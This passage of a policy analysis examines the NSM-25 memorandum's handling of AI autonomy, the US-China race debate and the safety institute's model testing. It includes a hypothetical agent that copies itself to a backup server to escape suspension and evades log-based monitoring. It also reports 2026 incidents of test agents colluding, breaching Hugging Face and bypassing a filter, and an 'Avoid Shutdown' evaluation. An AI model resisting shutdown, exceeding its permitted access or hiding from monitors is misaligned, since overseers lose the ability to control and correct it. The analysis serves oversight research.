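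The agency's engineers also loosen the model's refusals, because an agent that refuses to handle attack code cannot study an attack. They train it further on classified incident reports and give it a password that works on 4,000 machines. The institute never tested this version. The agency has to test it in realistic conditions if the use is high-impact, which it probably is. The rule on malicious software does not cover the agent because it is a defensive tool, so to classify the use as high-impact, officials would have to apply the general test and decide that the agent's actions could create significant risks.

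The assessors then work through the nine risks. They check the agent's accuracy, its data, its operators' training and its resistance to foreign hackers, and the agent does very well. They also have to record possible failure modes. The nine risks don't mention that the agent could resist being switched off, so the assessors will record this only if one of them thinks of it. If they do, the agency can build a separate shutdown that the agent cannot reach.

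An operator tries to suspend the agent for an update. The agent has a standing order to protect the network without interruption, so it has already copied itself to a backup server, where the copy keeps running. The Framework requires regular monitoring, and a technician who compares the server's workload with its schedule might find the copy within a day. If the monitoring relies on logs that the agent writes, she might not find it for months.

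When she finds the copy of the model on the backup server, the agency may well tell nobody outside. Its staff can report unsafe or anomalous uses through agency channels. NSM-25 also orders the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to develop ways of warning one another when an AI system that a contractor built or runs shows safety risks. That arrangement doesn't include the institute. Agencies must send the institute the results of their safety tests, but this requirement doesn't cover incidents in live operation. If the agency stayed silent, the institute's testers wouldn't know about the copy when the next company submitted a similar model, even though its discovery would be the best evidence anyone had about how such models behave.

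### The case that it was a proper beginning

A defender of the memorandum would argue that it acted early. In October 2024, AI agents struggled with long tasks, and President Biden's own Commerce Department considered loss of control speculative. Biden still put autonomy on the same list as biological and chemical weapons, and he appears to have been the first president to order a government body to test for it. The government had previously done nothing on the subject, and the memorandum made it one of an office's standing duties.

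It also makes sense to test capability first. A model that cannot act on its own for more than a few minutes cannot escape, whatever its tendencies. By measuring that ability in each new generation of models, the institute could have warned the president in time to write stricter rules. Withers praised this aspect in particular. He wrote that the 2023 executive order had contained many one-time reports, whereas the memorandum created a lasting capability, and that it would be reckless not to prepare for dramatic advances.

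The loose wording also supports this argument. Because Biden did not define autonomy, the institute could extend its tests as it learned more, and the clause on "other risks" let it test for deception without asking permission. If he had fixed a definition in 2024, testers might have spent 2026 measuring the wrong thing. The Framework was also easy to change, which Suresh Venkatasubramanian praised in Just Security as good tactics. The White House's deputies could have added loss of control to it at a single meeting.

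A detailed plan for AI systems that escape human control might also have set back efforts to address the risk. Skeptics would have called it science fiction. The AI Safety Institute needed the trust of companies and both political parties, so a modest clause that its testers carried out could do more good than an ambitious one that embarrassed them.

### The case that loss of control was marginal

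Little of the text concerns loss of control, which supports the opposite reading. The phrase "system autonomy" appears once in 21 pages. In comments for Just Security, Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, counted 45 uses of "safety" and 18 of "civil liberties" in the memorandum. It never uses the word "deception" and covers the concept only through a definition borrowed from the executive order.

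Nearly every clause on danger also assumes that a person would be to blame for the harm. The tools Biden wanted include processes for testing AI models' "applicability to harmful tasks", and the NSA's tests measure what AI could do for hackers "if misused". Near the start, Biden wrote that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if systems lack protections. Scharre called that line significant and took it to refer to accidents and to AI that people do not use properly, but he also observed that much of the memorandum is about falling behind competitors. According to SpaceDaily, an official told reporters that the administration had to "out-compete our adversaries" and counter their use of AI, describing a contest between states in which AI systems do what their owners want.

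On this view, the autonomy clauses are about misuse. A terrorist with an AI agent that works unattended is more dangerous than one who has to guide it, so a tester who cares only about terrorists would still want to measure autonomy. Nothing in section 3.3 requires any other motive. This reading also explains why section 4.2 omits autonomy. If autonomy worried Biden's staff because it helps enemies, they had no reason to list it as a risk in the government's own systems.

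The strongest point in the dispute is that the memorandum left a known danger off its list of things to watch for. The state of the science in 2024 is a good excuse for a vague test, but not for this omission, since adding the danger would have taken one more line and no new research. The memorandum made a reasonable start on autonomy in commercial models but barely addressed control of the government's own models.

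### What AI safety groups made of it

The Future of Life Institute, one of the groups most worried about loss of control, published a statement four days after the memorandum's release. In it, Hamza Chaudhry called the memorandum a "critical step" toward addressing the risks of unchecked AI development, especially in defense and weapons, and commended many of its actions. He had reservations about voluntary testing and a purely competitive approach to other countries. He did not mention autonomy, deception or systems that escape control, either to praise the new tests or to criticize the memorandum's gaps.

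The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit best known for a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, said even less about the memorandum's treatment of loss of control. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #43* summarized the memorandum's deadlines, the testing of two models, the work on nuclear and cyber threats, and several of the prohibited uses. It left out the autonomy tests. The same issue reported that Geoffrey Hinton had used his Nobel Prize to talk about the difficulty of controlling advanced AI, but did not connect this to the memorandum.

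These omissions are weak evidence, since a short statement leaves most things out. FLI also had good reason to welcome a document that strengthened the AI Safety Institute two weeks before an election that might lead to the institute's closure. Still, these organizations were the most likely to point it out if the memorandum had been a landmark on loss of control. Their reaction is consistent with the memorandum having helped their cause mainly by giving government testers a mandate. The experts in Just Security's collection wrote mostly about rights, secrecy and outside oversight, so the gap in section 4.2(c) drew little public criticism from either group.

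### The incidents of 2026

Within two years the risk was no longer speculative in NTIA's sense. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they did so mainly to find out how the test was scoring them. OpenAI said it did not establish until a week after the attack that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during tests with faulty settings, some as early as April. In September OpenAI reported that an agent in training had got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot.

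The Hugging Face attack was a temporary loss of control, even if the agents had no lasting aims of their own. Hundreds of agents cooperated in something no one had asked for, and for a week their developer could not have corrected them because it did not know what they had done. All these incidents can also be described as malfunction, since the agents were pursuing a score that people had set for them, the restrictions on them had gaps, and the companies stopped the activity once they understood it. That description may be enough for the Anthropic cases, where the settings were wrong, but it fits the Hugging Face attack less well.

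The incidents do not show that NSM-25 failed, because Trump had replaced it a month before the Hugging Face attack, no government agency was running the agents, and companies had always been free to decline its tests. An assessment of autonomous hacking, which section 3.3(e)(i) required, could have shown beforehand that such agents were able to break into well-defended systems and needed stronger containment. But OpenAI was already measuring that ability when the attack happened. The company still lacked a reliable estimate of how often the agents would go beyond their assigned targets, and Biden had not asked the institute to make one. Tests of a single model would also have revealed little about what a thousand copies might do together.

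The timing of the tests was an even bigger problem. Biden asked for them before "public deployment or release", but these agents did their damage while companies were still testing or training them. A government test at the end of development would have come too late, and a model could have escaped during the test itself. The memorandum directs testers to protect classified information and to keep foreign governments from mistaking their work for weapons development, but it does not explain how to contain the model. The AI Framework has the same gap, because it exempts AI that an agency is using "in controlled testing conditions" to carry out the required tests and assumes that those conditions really are controlled.

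## Whether competition with China undercuts the safety measures

Better containment and longer tests take time, so a government trying to stay ahead of China has a reason to resist the delay. Biden's staff thought that a country in the lead would have time to be careful and could write the rules that others follow. Their critics think that the effort to keep the lead uses up that time and frightens China into hurrying too.

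### What Biden asked of his diplomats

In section 5 of the memorandum, Biden gave the State Department 120 days, until 21 February 2025, to write a strategy for promoting international norms on AI. The strategy had to cover allies, the United Nations, the Group of 7 and technical bodies. The norms were to match US domestic policy as closely as possible, as well as documents the United States already supported, such as the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers.

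China had a small place in this plan. The White House text requires the strategy to include "guidance on engaging with competitors" but gives no further detail. Yet the precedents Biden cited included the agreements against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the Soviet Union joined the nuclear and biological treaties. Those treaties are better precedents for bargaining with a rival than for agreeing on norms with allies. Hamza Chaudhry, in a statement for the Future of Life Institute, called active work with strategic competitors "critical" to responsible AI development.

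Despite the memorandum's thin wording, the administration did engage with China on AI risk. It had already held talks on the subject in Geneva, and three weeks after signing the memorandum, Biden agreed with Xi that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The argument for staying ahead

The case for keeping an American lead has three premises. The United States is ahead in frontier AI, a leader has time that a follower lacks, and Americans would use that time and their influence more responsibly than the Chinese government would. If all three are true, keeping the lead makes the world safer. Biden wrote in section 3 of the memorandum that American leadership helps like-minded countries "collectively mitigate the risks of AI misuse and accidents". In section 1 he warned that losing the lead would erode safety and democratic norms worldwide.

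Jake Sullivan defended the policy in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* in August 2025, seven months after he left office. He wanted the United States and China to "compete like hell", with guardrails to keep the competition from turning into war. Washington and Moscow had spent decades building weapons while negotiating over them, and he thought Washington and Beijing could do the same with AI. He doubted that any grand bargain could end the rivalry, which he called a "chronic condition", and he rejected regime change in China as a goal.

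Sullivan illustrated the norms at stake with a 2019 case in which the general manager of the Houston Rockets posted a comment supporting protesters in Hong Kong. By Sullivan's account, the Chinese government pressed the league until it largely gave way. If the whole world ran on Chinese AI, he said, Beijing could penalize speech everywhere. This is a serious reason to want American systems to prevail, but it concerns freedom rather than safety, since a model that escapes its operators' control is no less dangerous for having been built in a democracy.

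Ben Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best defense of building a lead in computing power was that "it buys us time", and that a country that wasted that time would get "zero points". People who worry about loss of control could make the same argument, but Buchanan was talking mainly about adopting AI for defense and intelligence work before rivals did. In June 2025 he had said he wanted the United States to have some security applications "before China does, full stop", according to Legal Tech News' *Former White House Special Adviser* (2025). He disclosed to ChinaTalk that he advises Anthropic and other AI and cyber companies, some of which benefit if Washington treats American AI as a strategic asset.

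A lead in AI allows more time for safety only if the leading country slows down and lets its rival catch up a little. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes what became known as the Sullivan doctrine, under which the United States tried to stay several generations ahead in AI and semiconductors. A government that wants the largest possible lead will be reluctant to give up six months of it for tests. The memorandum did not provide for such a delay, since it gave no official the power to slow a developer down.

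Sullivan also gave the most extreme risks low priority in his own thinking. He sorted AI's effects into security, economics, society and "existential" questions, and called the last group "too imponderable at the moment". When his interviewer, Nathan Labenz, pushed back, Sullivan said he took these risks seriously but felt less equipped to address them, and that work on nearer problems such as hacking would "build muscles" for the harder ones. That approach is reasonable if dangerous systems are many years away, but a poor plan if they arrive in two or three years, a possibility he told Labenz policymakers had to allow for.

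### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

The most careful case against racing came out within months of the memorandum. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from what supporters of a race already believe. They take superintelligence to mean AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they grant two premises:

- The first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, because its abilities would jump suddenly and could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent.
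- Governments are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean, and care above all about survival.

They argue that anyone who accepts these premises should be afraid to race. If superintelligence can disarm a nuclear power, then China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centers before the work was finished. Washington could avoid this danger only if China failed to understand the stakes, which contradicts the premises; if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely for something so large; or if China thought it could win the race, which means that America might lose.

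Katzke and Futerman also discuss the risk of losing control of such a system, though they don't claim to know how likely that is. A system that could overpower China's armed forces could presumably overpower America's too, so losing control of it would threaten the country that built it. The sudden jump in capability that would make the system decisive would also, in theory, make it hardest to control, and competition would push developers to finish before their safeguards were ready. Even if the system stayed under control, whoever commanded it would probably have more power at home than democratic checks could restrain.

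They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The difference lies in what each government wants most.

| Each side's preference | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Race while the other holds back | Both hold back |
| Second | Both hold back | Race while the other holds back |
| Third | Both race | Both race |
| Worst | Hold back while the other races | Hold back while the other races |

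In a prisoner's dilemma, a government does better by racing no matter what its rival does. In a trust dilemma, it races only if it expects its rival to race, so a reliable way for each to check on the other could prevent a race.

The worse it would be to be left behind, the more a country must trust its rival before holding back makes sense. Suppose that in the trust dilemma a country gets 4 points if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 1 if it holds back alone. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one half. But if being left behind is a catastrophe worth −7 instead of 1, holding back is worth 11p − 7, and p has to be above nine tenths.

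*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, is probably right that the United States and China would both be better off if both held back from building superintelligence. But its premise that superintelligence would be decisive also explains why frightened governments might not hold back. The more decisive it would be, the worse it is to be left behind, and the more certain each government must be of the other's restraint before it holds back itself.

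Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, start from the same fear of sabotage and hope to use it as a deterrent. They observe that states can already threaten one another's AI projects, for instance with cyberattacks, and have good reason to do so when a project would upset the balance of power. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that governments may not bid for dominance if they all know that doing so would invite sabotage. They say they are not recommending attacks, and they oppose attempts to seize a strategic monopoly through superintelligence.

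Deterrence of this kind requires each side to notice a dangerous project in time and to tell it apart from an ordinary one. A mistake could start the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. Sullivan told Labenz that it was too soon to borrow a framework from nuclear deterrence, and he preferred to leave American intentions about strategic dominance ambiguous. Ambiguity is useful in negotiations, but it also allows a nervous rival to assume that the United States is seeking dominance.

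### Whether NSM-25 declared a race

Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the usual American aim of keeping a general technological advantage, which they say need not include such a race. Their target was closer to the proposal of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, than to policies like Biden's. In November 2024 the commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Biden did not propose such a program. He wanted agencies to use commercial models, and hoped to gain much of the advantage by using them well.

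In practice, staying generally ahead in AI is less distinct from racing to superintelligence than it sounds. The chips, engineers and data centers that keep a country ahead are the ones it would need to build superintelligence. A planner in Beijing who read that the United States "must lead the world's development" of safe AI could not tell where Biden meant to stop. Sullivan did not firmly separate the two goals either. When he and Labenz discussed who would first develop superintelligence or something like it, he said, "I would like to see The United States win that race."

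Labenz asked whether American limits on chip exports might provoke China as the 1941 oil embargo provoked Japan. Sullivan answered that the limits covered only the most advanced chips and that he had seen no evidence of China deciding to fight over them. He added that people who call the controls provocative also tend to call them useless. The first two points are good. The third does not apply to Labenz, who replied that he expected the controls to limit China's AI, at least in the short term.

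### How large the lead is

A three-year lead over China could leave time for a great deal of safety work, but a three-month lead might not be long enough for one round of tests and repairs. Sullivan told Labenz that America was ahead and that "we could debate by how much". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in 2026 that the United States still had an advantage but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that November that China was probably "many years behind" in its effort to make its own chips. A country that is behind in chips can still be much closer in models if it buys or rents foreign hardware or copies what others have learned.

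Sullivan and Tal Feldman, in an article reprinted as Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describe a dispute over how fast rivals can copy AI advances. Some people expect fast imitation, while others expect catching up to become slower and costlier. If imitation is fast, each American advance also speeds up China, and the US lead leaves little room to be careful.

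Independent testers could settle much of this by giving the best American and Chinese models the same tasks every few months and recording how long one side takes to match the other. They would also need access to unreleased models, since either country's strongest model may be one that outsiders have never used. The lag would matter only when compared with the number of months it takes to make a new model safe enough to release, a figure that no one in this debate provides.

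### Whether safety work needs a lead

Some safety work requires being near the frontier of AI development. Researchers cannot study how a highly capable model deceives its testers until somebody has built one, and the AI Safety Institute could ask for early access to the best models because American companies made them. A lead also makes it easier to pause, since a company that is a year ahead can spend two months on a flaw and still be first.

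Other safety work doesn't require a lead over China. A method for seeing what happens inside a model, or for keeping an agent inside its sandbox, helps whoever adopts it. A country may also gain when its rival adopts the method, because an escaped Chinese agent could damage American computers as easily as an American one could. Bessent seemed to accept this in November 2026, when he said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was quoting a public speech.

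The strongest evidence that a lead does not produce caution by itself comes from developers' own statements in 2026. In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", a phrase that Katzke and Futerman quote as an example of the case for racing. In September 2026 he published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and having governments cooperate. According to ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

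Amodei's two positions are compatible, because he can want his side to win and also want everyone to slow down. But Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to the evaluators, which Altman promised to match, and neither company promised to slow down alone. If the leading American developers feel they can't slow down while racing mainly against each other, a longer lead over China would not give them time to do so. Any rule that slowed them would have to bind their American rivals first.

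A fair test of whether a lead improves safety would compare how developers act when they are comfortably ahead with how they act when a competitor is close. A lead improves safety if developers who have one regularly delay models to fix safety problems and hurry when they don't, but not if they release just as fast either way. Governments could collect the dates of internal warnings, fixes and releases, but companies now disclose too little for outsiders to do so.

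### Whether Beijing fears loss of control

Restraint is much easier to negotiate if both governments think an uncontrolled system would hurt them. Xi has said roughly this. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This appeal went further than his 2024 understanding with Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, little further cooperation had followed by May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue between their governments.

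The talks then moved faster. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that after Xi's visit to Washington in September, China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI-related incidents. Bessent said the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

These statements are weak evidence of fear. Neither government wants a machine to start a war, so promising to keep a person involved requires almost no concession. A government can also use the phrase "human control" to mean that its own officials should control AI, which is as much about censorship as about runaway systems. Bessent said in May that he aimed to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which is a concern about misuse. Neither side had stopped competing, either. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting,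 the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips it rents abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent still called an American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Trump was more reluctant than Xi to accept common rules. On the day they met, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's greater openness to such rules may reflect China's wish to slow a competitor that is ahead of it, since the country that is behind usually gains more from limits on both.

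Sacrifices would be better evidence than speeches that Beijing or Washington takes AI safety seriously. Beijing, for example, could hold back a leading Chinese model because testers could not control it, or force a company to shut down a profitable agent. It could also use the new channel to report an embarrassing accident in one of its laboratories before the Americans found out.

### Whether anyone could check an agreement

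Katzke and Futerman rely on verification. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy, and that past verification regimes have succeeded under these conditions. This is the least convincing part of their argument, because the companies nearest to superintelligence, if any are near it, make products that hundreds of millions of people use and train the next versions on the same kinds of chips. Labenz pointed out to Sullivan that satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show what a data center is computing.

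Verification also conflicts with the memorandum's order that agencies help protect American training methods and model weights from foreign spies. An inspector who can confirm what a laboratory is training may learn some of those secrets. A government therefore cannot fully reassure a rival about its projects while keeping them secret enough to protect its lead.

How much verification is needed depends on what the two countries agree to do. An incident channel needs very little, because each government warns the other when it chooses to. But Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that both countries would first have to make their companies report serious incidents at home, and then settle on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought an agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. The domestic step matters because a government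 can't warn of an incident before anyone at home has recognized it. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

The Shenzhen promise about military operations is much harder to check, because an officer who approves a machine's plan in four seconds still counts as "involved". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that nine days after the meeting neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. A limit on training would be harder to agree on but might be easier to verify in part. The largest data centers use so much electricity that a government would struggle to hide one, though inspectors would still need a way to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary work.

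The United States and China could run a trial to test whether inspectors can verify a limit on training runs without learning the other country's secrets. Each government would open one data center to the other's inspectors and try to hide a training run above an agreed size, while its own security staff recorded what the inspectors learned about its models. If the inspectors found the hidden runs without learning the secrets, the case for a verified limit would be much stronger. If they missed the runs, or could find them only with access that exposed the secrets, Sullivan's managed competition would be the more realistic policy, and the safety of each country's systems would depend mainly on its own rules.

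## What was carried out between October 2024 and June 2026

With no inspection agreement between the United States and China, the safety of American AI in these years depended mainly on what American agencies and companies did. NSM-25 was in force for 589 days, and Trump was president for 501 of them. Every task with a deadline in the public text came due at least once in that time. The last to come due was the guidance on computational biology and chemistry, on 17 April 2026. The AI Safety Institute's record is the easiest to follow because it published much of its work, while the intelligence agencies' record is the hardest to follow.

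### Biden's last three months

On 20 November 2024 the institute set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of agencies that would test advanced models together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* said the group put into practice the government-wide approach the memorandum had ordered. The first members came from the Pentagon (including the NSA), the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health.

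The taskforce was a sensible answer to the institute's shortage of money and staff, because it let the institute borrow experts and equipment from much larger agencies. The announcement listed nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more" as subjects for testing, but did not name autonomy. The taskforce continued after the change of president, and NIST reported in May 2026 that more than 10 agencies were taking part.

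The day before the taskforce announcement, the institute and its British counterpart published their joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had released that model on 22 October 2024, two days before Biden signed the memorandum, and the company's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* already mentioned the tests. The memorandum therefore did not prompt the tests, but they show what the institute could already do.

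According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the US institute gave the model 40 public hacking challenges. The model solved 13, one fewer than the best comparison model. It usually did much worse than human experts on multiple-choice questions about biology research, but with bioinformatics software it sometimes beat them. Both institutes also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and most of the public ones the US institute tried worked.

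The second model was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The two institutes published their results on 18 December in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Experts from the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency helped with the hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. o1 solved 18 of the 40 hacking challenges, against 14 for the best comparison model. The improvement was in cryptography, and elsewhere o1 did about as well as models already on sale.

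The two official accounts of the British hacking tests differ on o1's score for apprentice-level tasks. The summary on NIST's website lists 36 percent for o1 and 46 percent for the best comparison model. The full technical report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), lists 46 percent for both.

### What the tests measured about autonomy

Biden had asked whether models could act maliciously on their own and whether they could automate the building of other dangerous models. The technical report on o1 discusses the second question in similar terms, noting that a model that is poor at hacking might still help someone develop one that is good at it.

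To measure this, the US institute gave o1 nine machine-learning problems. In one, the model had to train a program to identify sea creatures in underwater photographs. Each attempt ended when the model finished or reached a limit of 100 messages or two hours of running time. A score of 0 percent meant no improvement on a simple starting solution, and 100 percent meant matching the best known human result, or a perfect score where no human result was available. o1 averaged 48 percent, and the best comparison model averaged 49 percent. When the testers counted only the best of ten attempts at each problem, o1's average rose to 81 percent, so a user who tried repeatedly and kept the best attempt would get much better results.

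Small differences between these scores mean little. The upgraded Claude averaged 57 percent in the November results and 49 percent in the December results, apparently on the same public collection of problems. The model had not changed, so a change in the testers' setup, or chance, moved its score by more than the gap between Claude and o1.

The British institute ran the test closest to loss of control, although it classed the test as software engineering. In a task called "Avoid Shutdown", the model has to make sure a program writes a particular value to a file after the model has been shut down. An adversary may try to prevent this, for instance by killing every process the model started. In one version, the model cannot read the adversary's code. Claude succeeded in 21 percent of attempts and o1 in 11 percent. With ten attempts at each of 28 variants, Claude solved 71 percent of the variants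 at least once and o1 57 percent.

An agent would need similar skills to keep a copy of itself running after an operator suspended it. But the testers told the models to do this, so the test did not measure how often either model would resist a shutdown without being told to.

Other results suggest that neither model could have kept up an escape for long. o1 succeeded in 55 percent of attempts at tasks that take a human expert less than an hour, but only 12 percent at longer ones. Two of the three longer tasks involved machine learning, and o1 succeeded in 2 percent of attempts at those. This weakness was a real protection in late 2024, but the results soon went out of date because they depended on it.

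In the machine-learning tests, the US institute gave the agents internet access and elevated privileges inside their containers, the closed software environments in which they ran. That was a reasonable risk with models that could rarely finish an hour's work, but the same arrangement could have been dangerous with the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

The two institutes warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that o1 was safe or fit to release. Their access had been brief, and the version they tested lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned to add. They could not have cleared the model in any case, because the memorandum did not define a dangerous score.

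### A guide to misuse

On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, the institute released a second draft of its guidelines for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST, 2025). The draft cites the memorandum's order for such guidance. Its seven objectives begin with identifying how people might misuse a model and end with disclosing how the developer manages that risk.

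Under the guidelines, developers should look at marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people could already do. A model that explains how to culture a bacterium adds little if any textbook does the same, but it may add a great deal if it also corrects the mistakes that usually make beginners fail. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft incorporated comments from more than 70 experts and added long appendices on hacking and on chemical and biological misuse. Biden had told the institute to explain how to measure those dangers.

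The draft covers most of what he asked for, but a footnote excludes accidental harms to public safety. Another footnote quotes Executive Order 14110's whole definition of a dual-use foundation model, including the part about evading human control, yet the guidelines cover only deliberate misuse by people. They give developers no advice on an agent that ignores its instructions. This is the clearest case of the institute choosing a narrower subject when it could have included loss of control.

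The comment period ran until 15 March 2025, and the guidance was due on 22 April. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), a company blog post later updated, described the guide as a draft still active in August 2025. This is thin evidence, but it suggests the institute missed the deadline for a final version.

### In force without its parent order

Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, three days after he revoked Executive Order 14110. He told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and identify whatever conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI. Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind the conflicting actions as appropriate. If that took time, they were to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed. The Arms Control Association described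 the new order as requiring officials to terminate all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI models, which is broader than the order's wording.

The agencies could not rescind a president's memorandum themselves, so NSM-25's orders still bound them. But the AI Framework allowed waivers, and a Chief AI Officer could have read the new order as encouragement to use them. The national security adviser, who was supposed to receive the agencies' reports on carrying out the memorandum, was also one of the people deciding whether it conflicted with the new policy.

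Executive Order 14179 also required OMB to revise the civilian rules in M-24-10. On 3 April 2025 OMB replaced them with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. OMB kept much of the earlier framework, including Chief AI Officers, governance boards, inventories, minimum practices and waivers. It merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into one, called high-impact AI, and put more emphasis on fast adoption. The rules still did not cover national security systems.

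Biden had wanted the AI Framework to match M-24-10 and any successor as closely as possible, so M-24-10's replacement by M-25-21 gave the White House a reason to revise the Framework. Until it did, the two sets of rules differed. M-25-21 gave civilian agencies a year, until April 2026, to document their use of the new minimum practices. The Framework's formal deadline for national security agencies was about a year earlier, on 22 April 2025.

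The 22 April deadline was the most important in the memorandum. The institute's first tests and guidance were due then, as were each department's rules on using AI in national security systems. But officials who missed the deadline answered only to the White House, which had not decided whether it wanted the work. The memorandum had not been revoked, so its orders remained valid, but this does not show that anyone was pressing agencies to obey them.

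Some later policy contradicted the memorandum. The U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) was due to report to the president on its work under the memorandum by 21 July 2025, but by then the Trump administration had largely shut the agency down. Trump also worked against Biden's order to bring in foreign AI experts by imposing a $100,000 payment on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, in September 2025. The policy allowed exceptions in the national interest.

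### From AISI to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports his complaint that officials had used national security as an excuse for "censorship and regulations", and his promise that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint was misplaced as a criticism of the institute, because its tests and guidelines were voluntary.

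CAISI's testing role differed little from its predecessor's. CAISI stayed inside NIST and became industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial models, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month. The memorandum had given the old institute that job in almost the same words.

The choice of dangers changed more. Lutnick wanted CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He also mentioned foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, but not autonomy. Testing is the usual way to demonstrate a risk, so a body that tests only for risks already demonstrated may never find new ones, including loss of control.

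Observers disagreed about what the renaming meant. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation and speed. The language did change as Carvao described, but the institute's work over the following year looked more like the continuation MacKenzie described.

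CAISI continued to test American companies' products. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that US and UK government testers examined the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic says the vulnerabilities they found helped it strengthen its defenses. As part of its new foreign assignment, CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their tasks.

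Trump's AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, two days after the first yearly reports under NSM-25 were due. Most of it concerned winning a race with China and removing regulations. But it also recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, working with the developers and with agencies that had expertise in weapons and hacking. Biden had ordered a similar division of labor. The plan also directed agencies to recruit leading AI researchers and keep their tests up to date.

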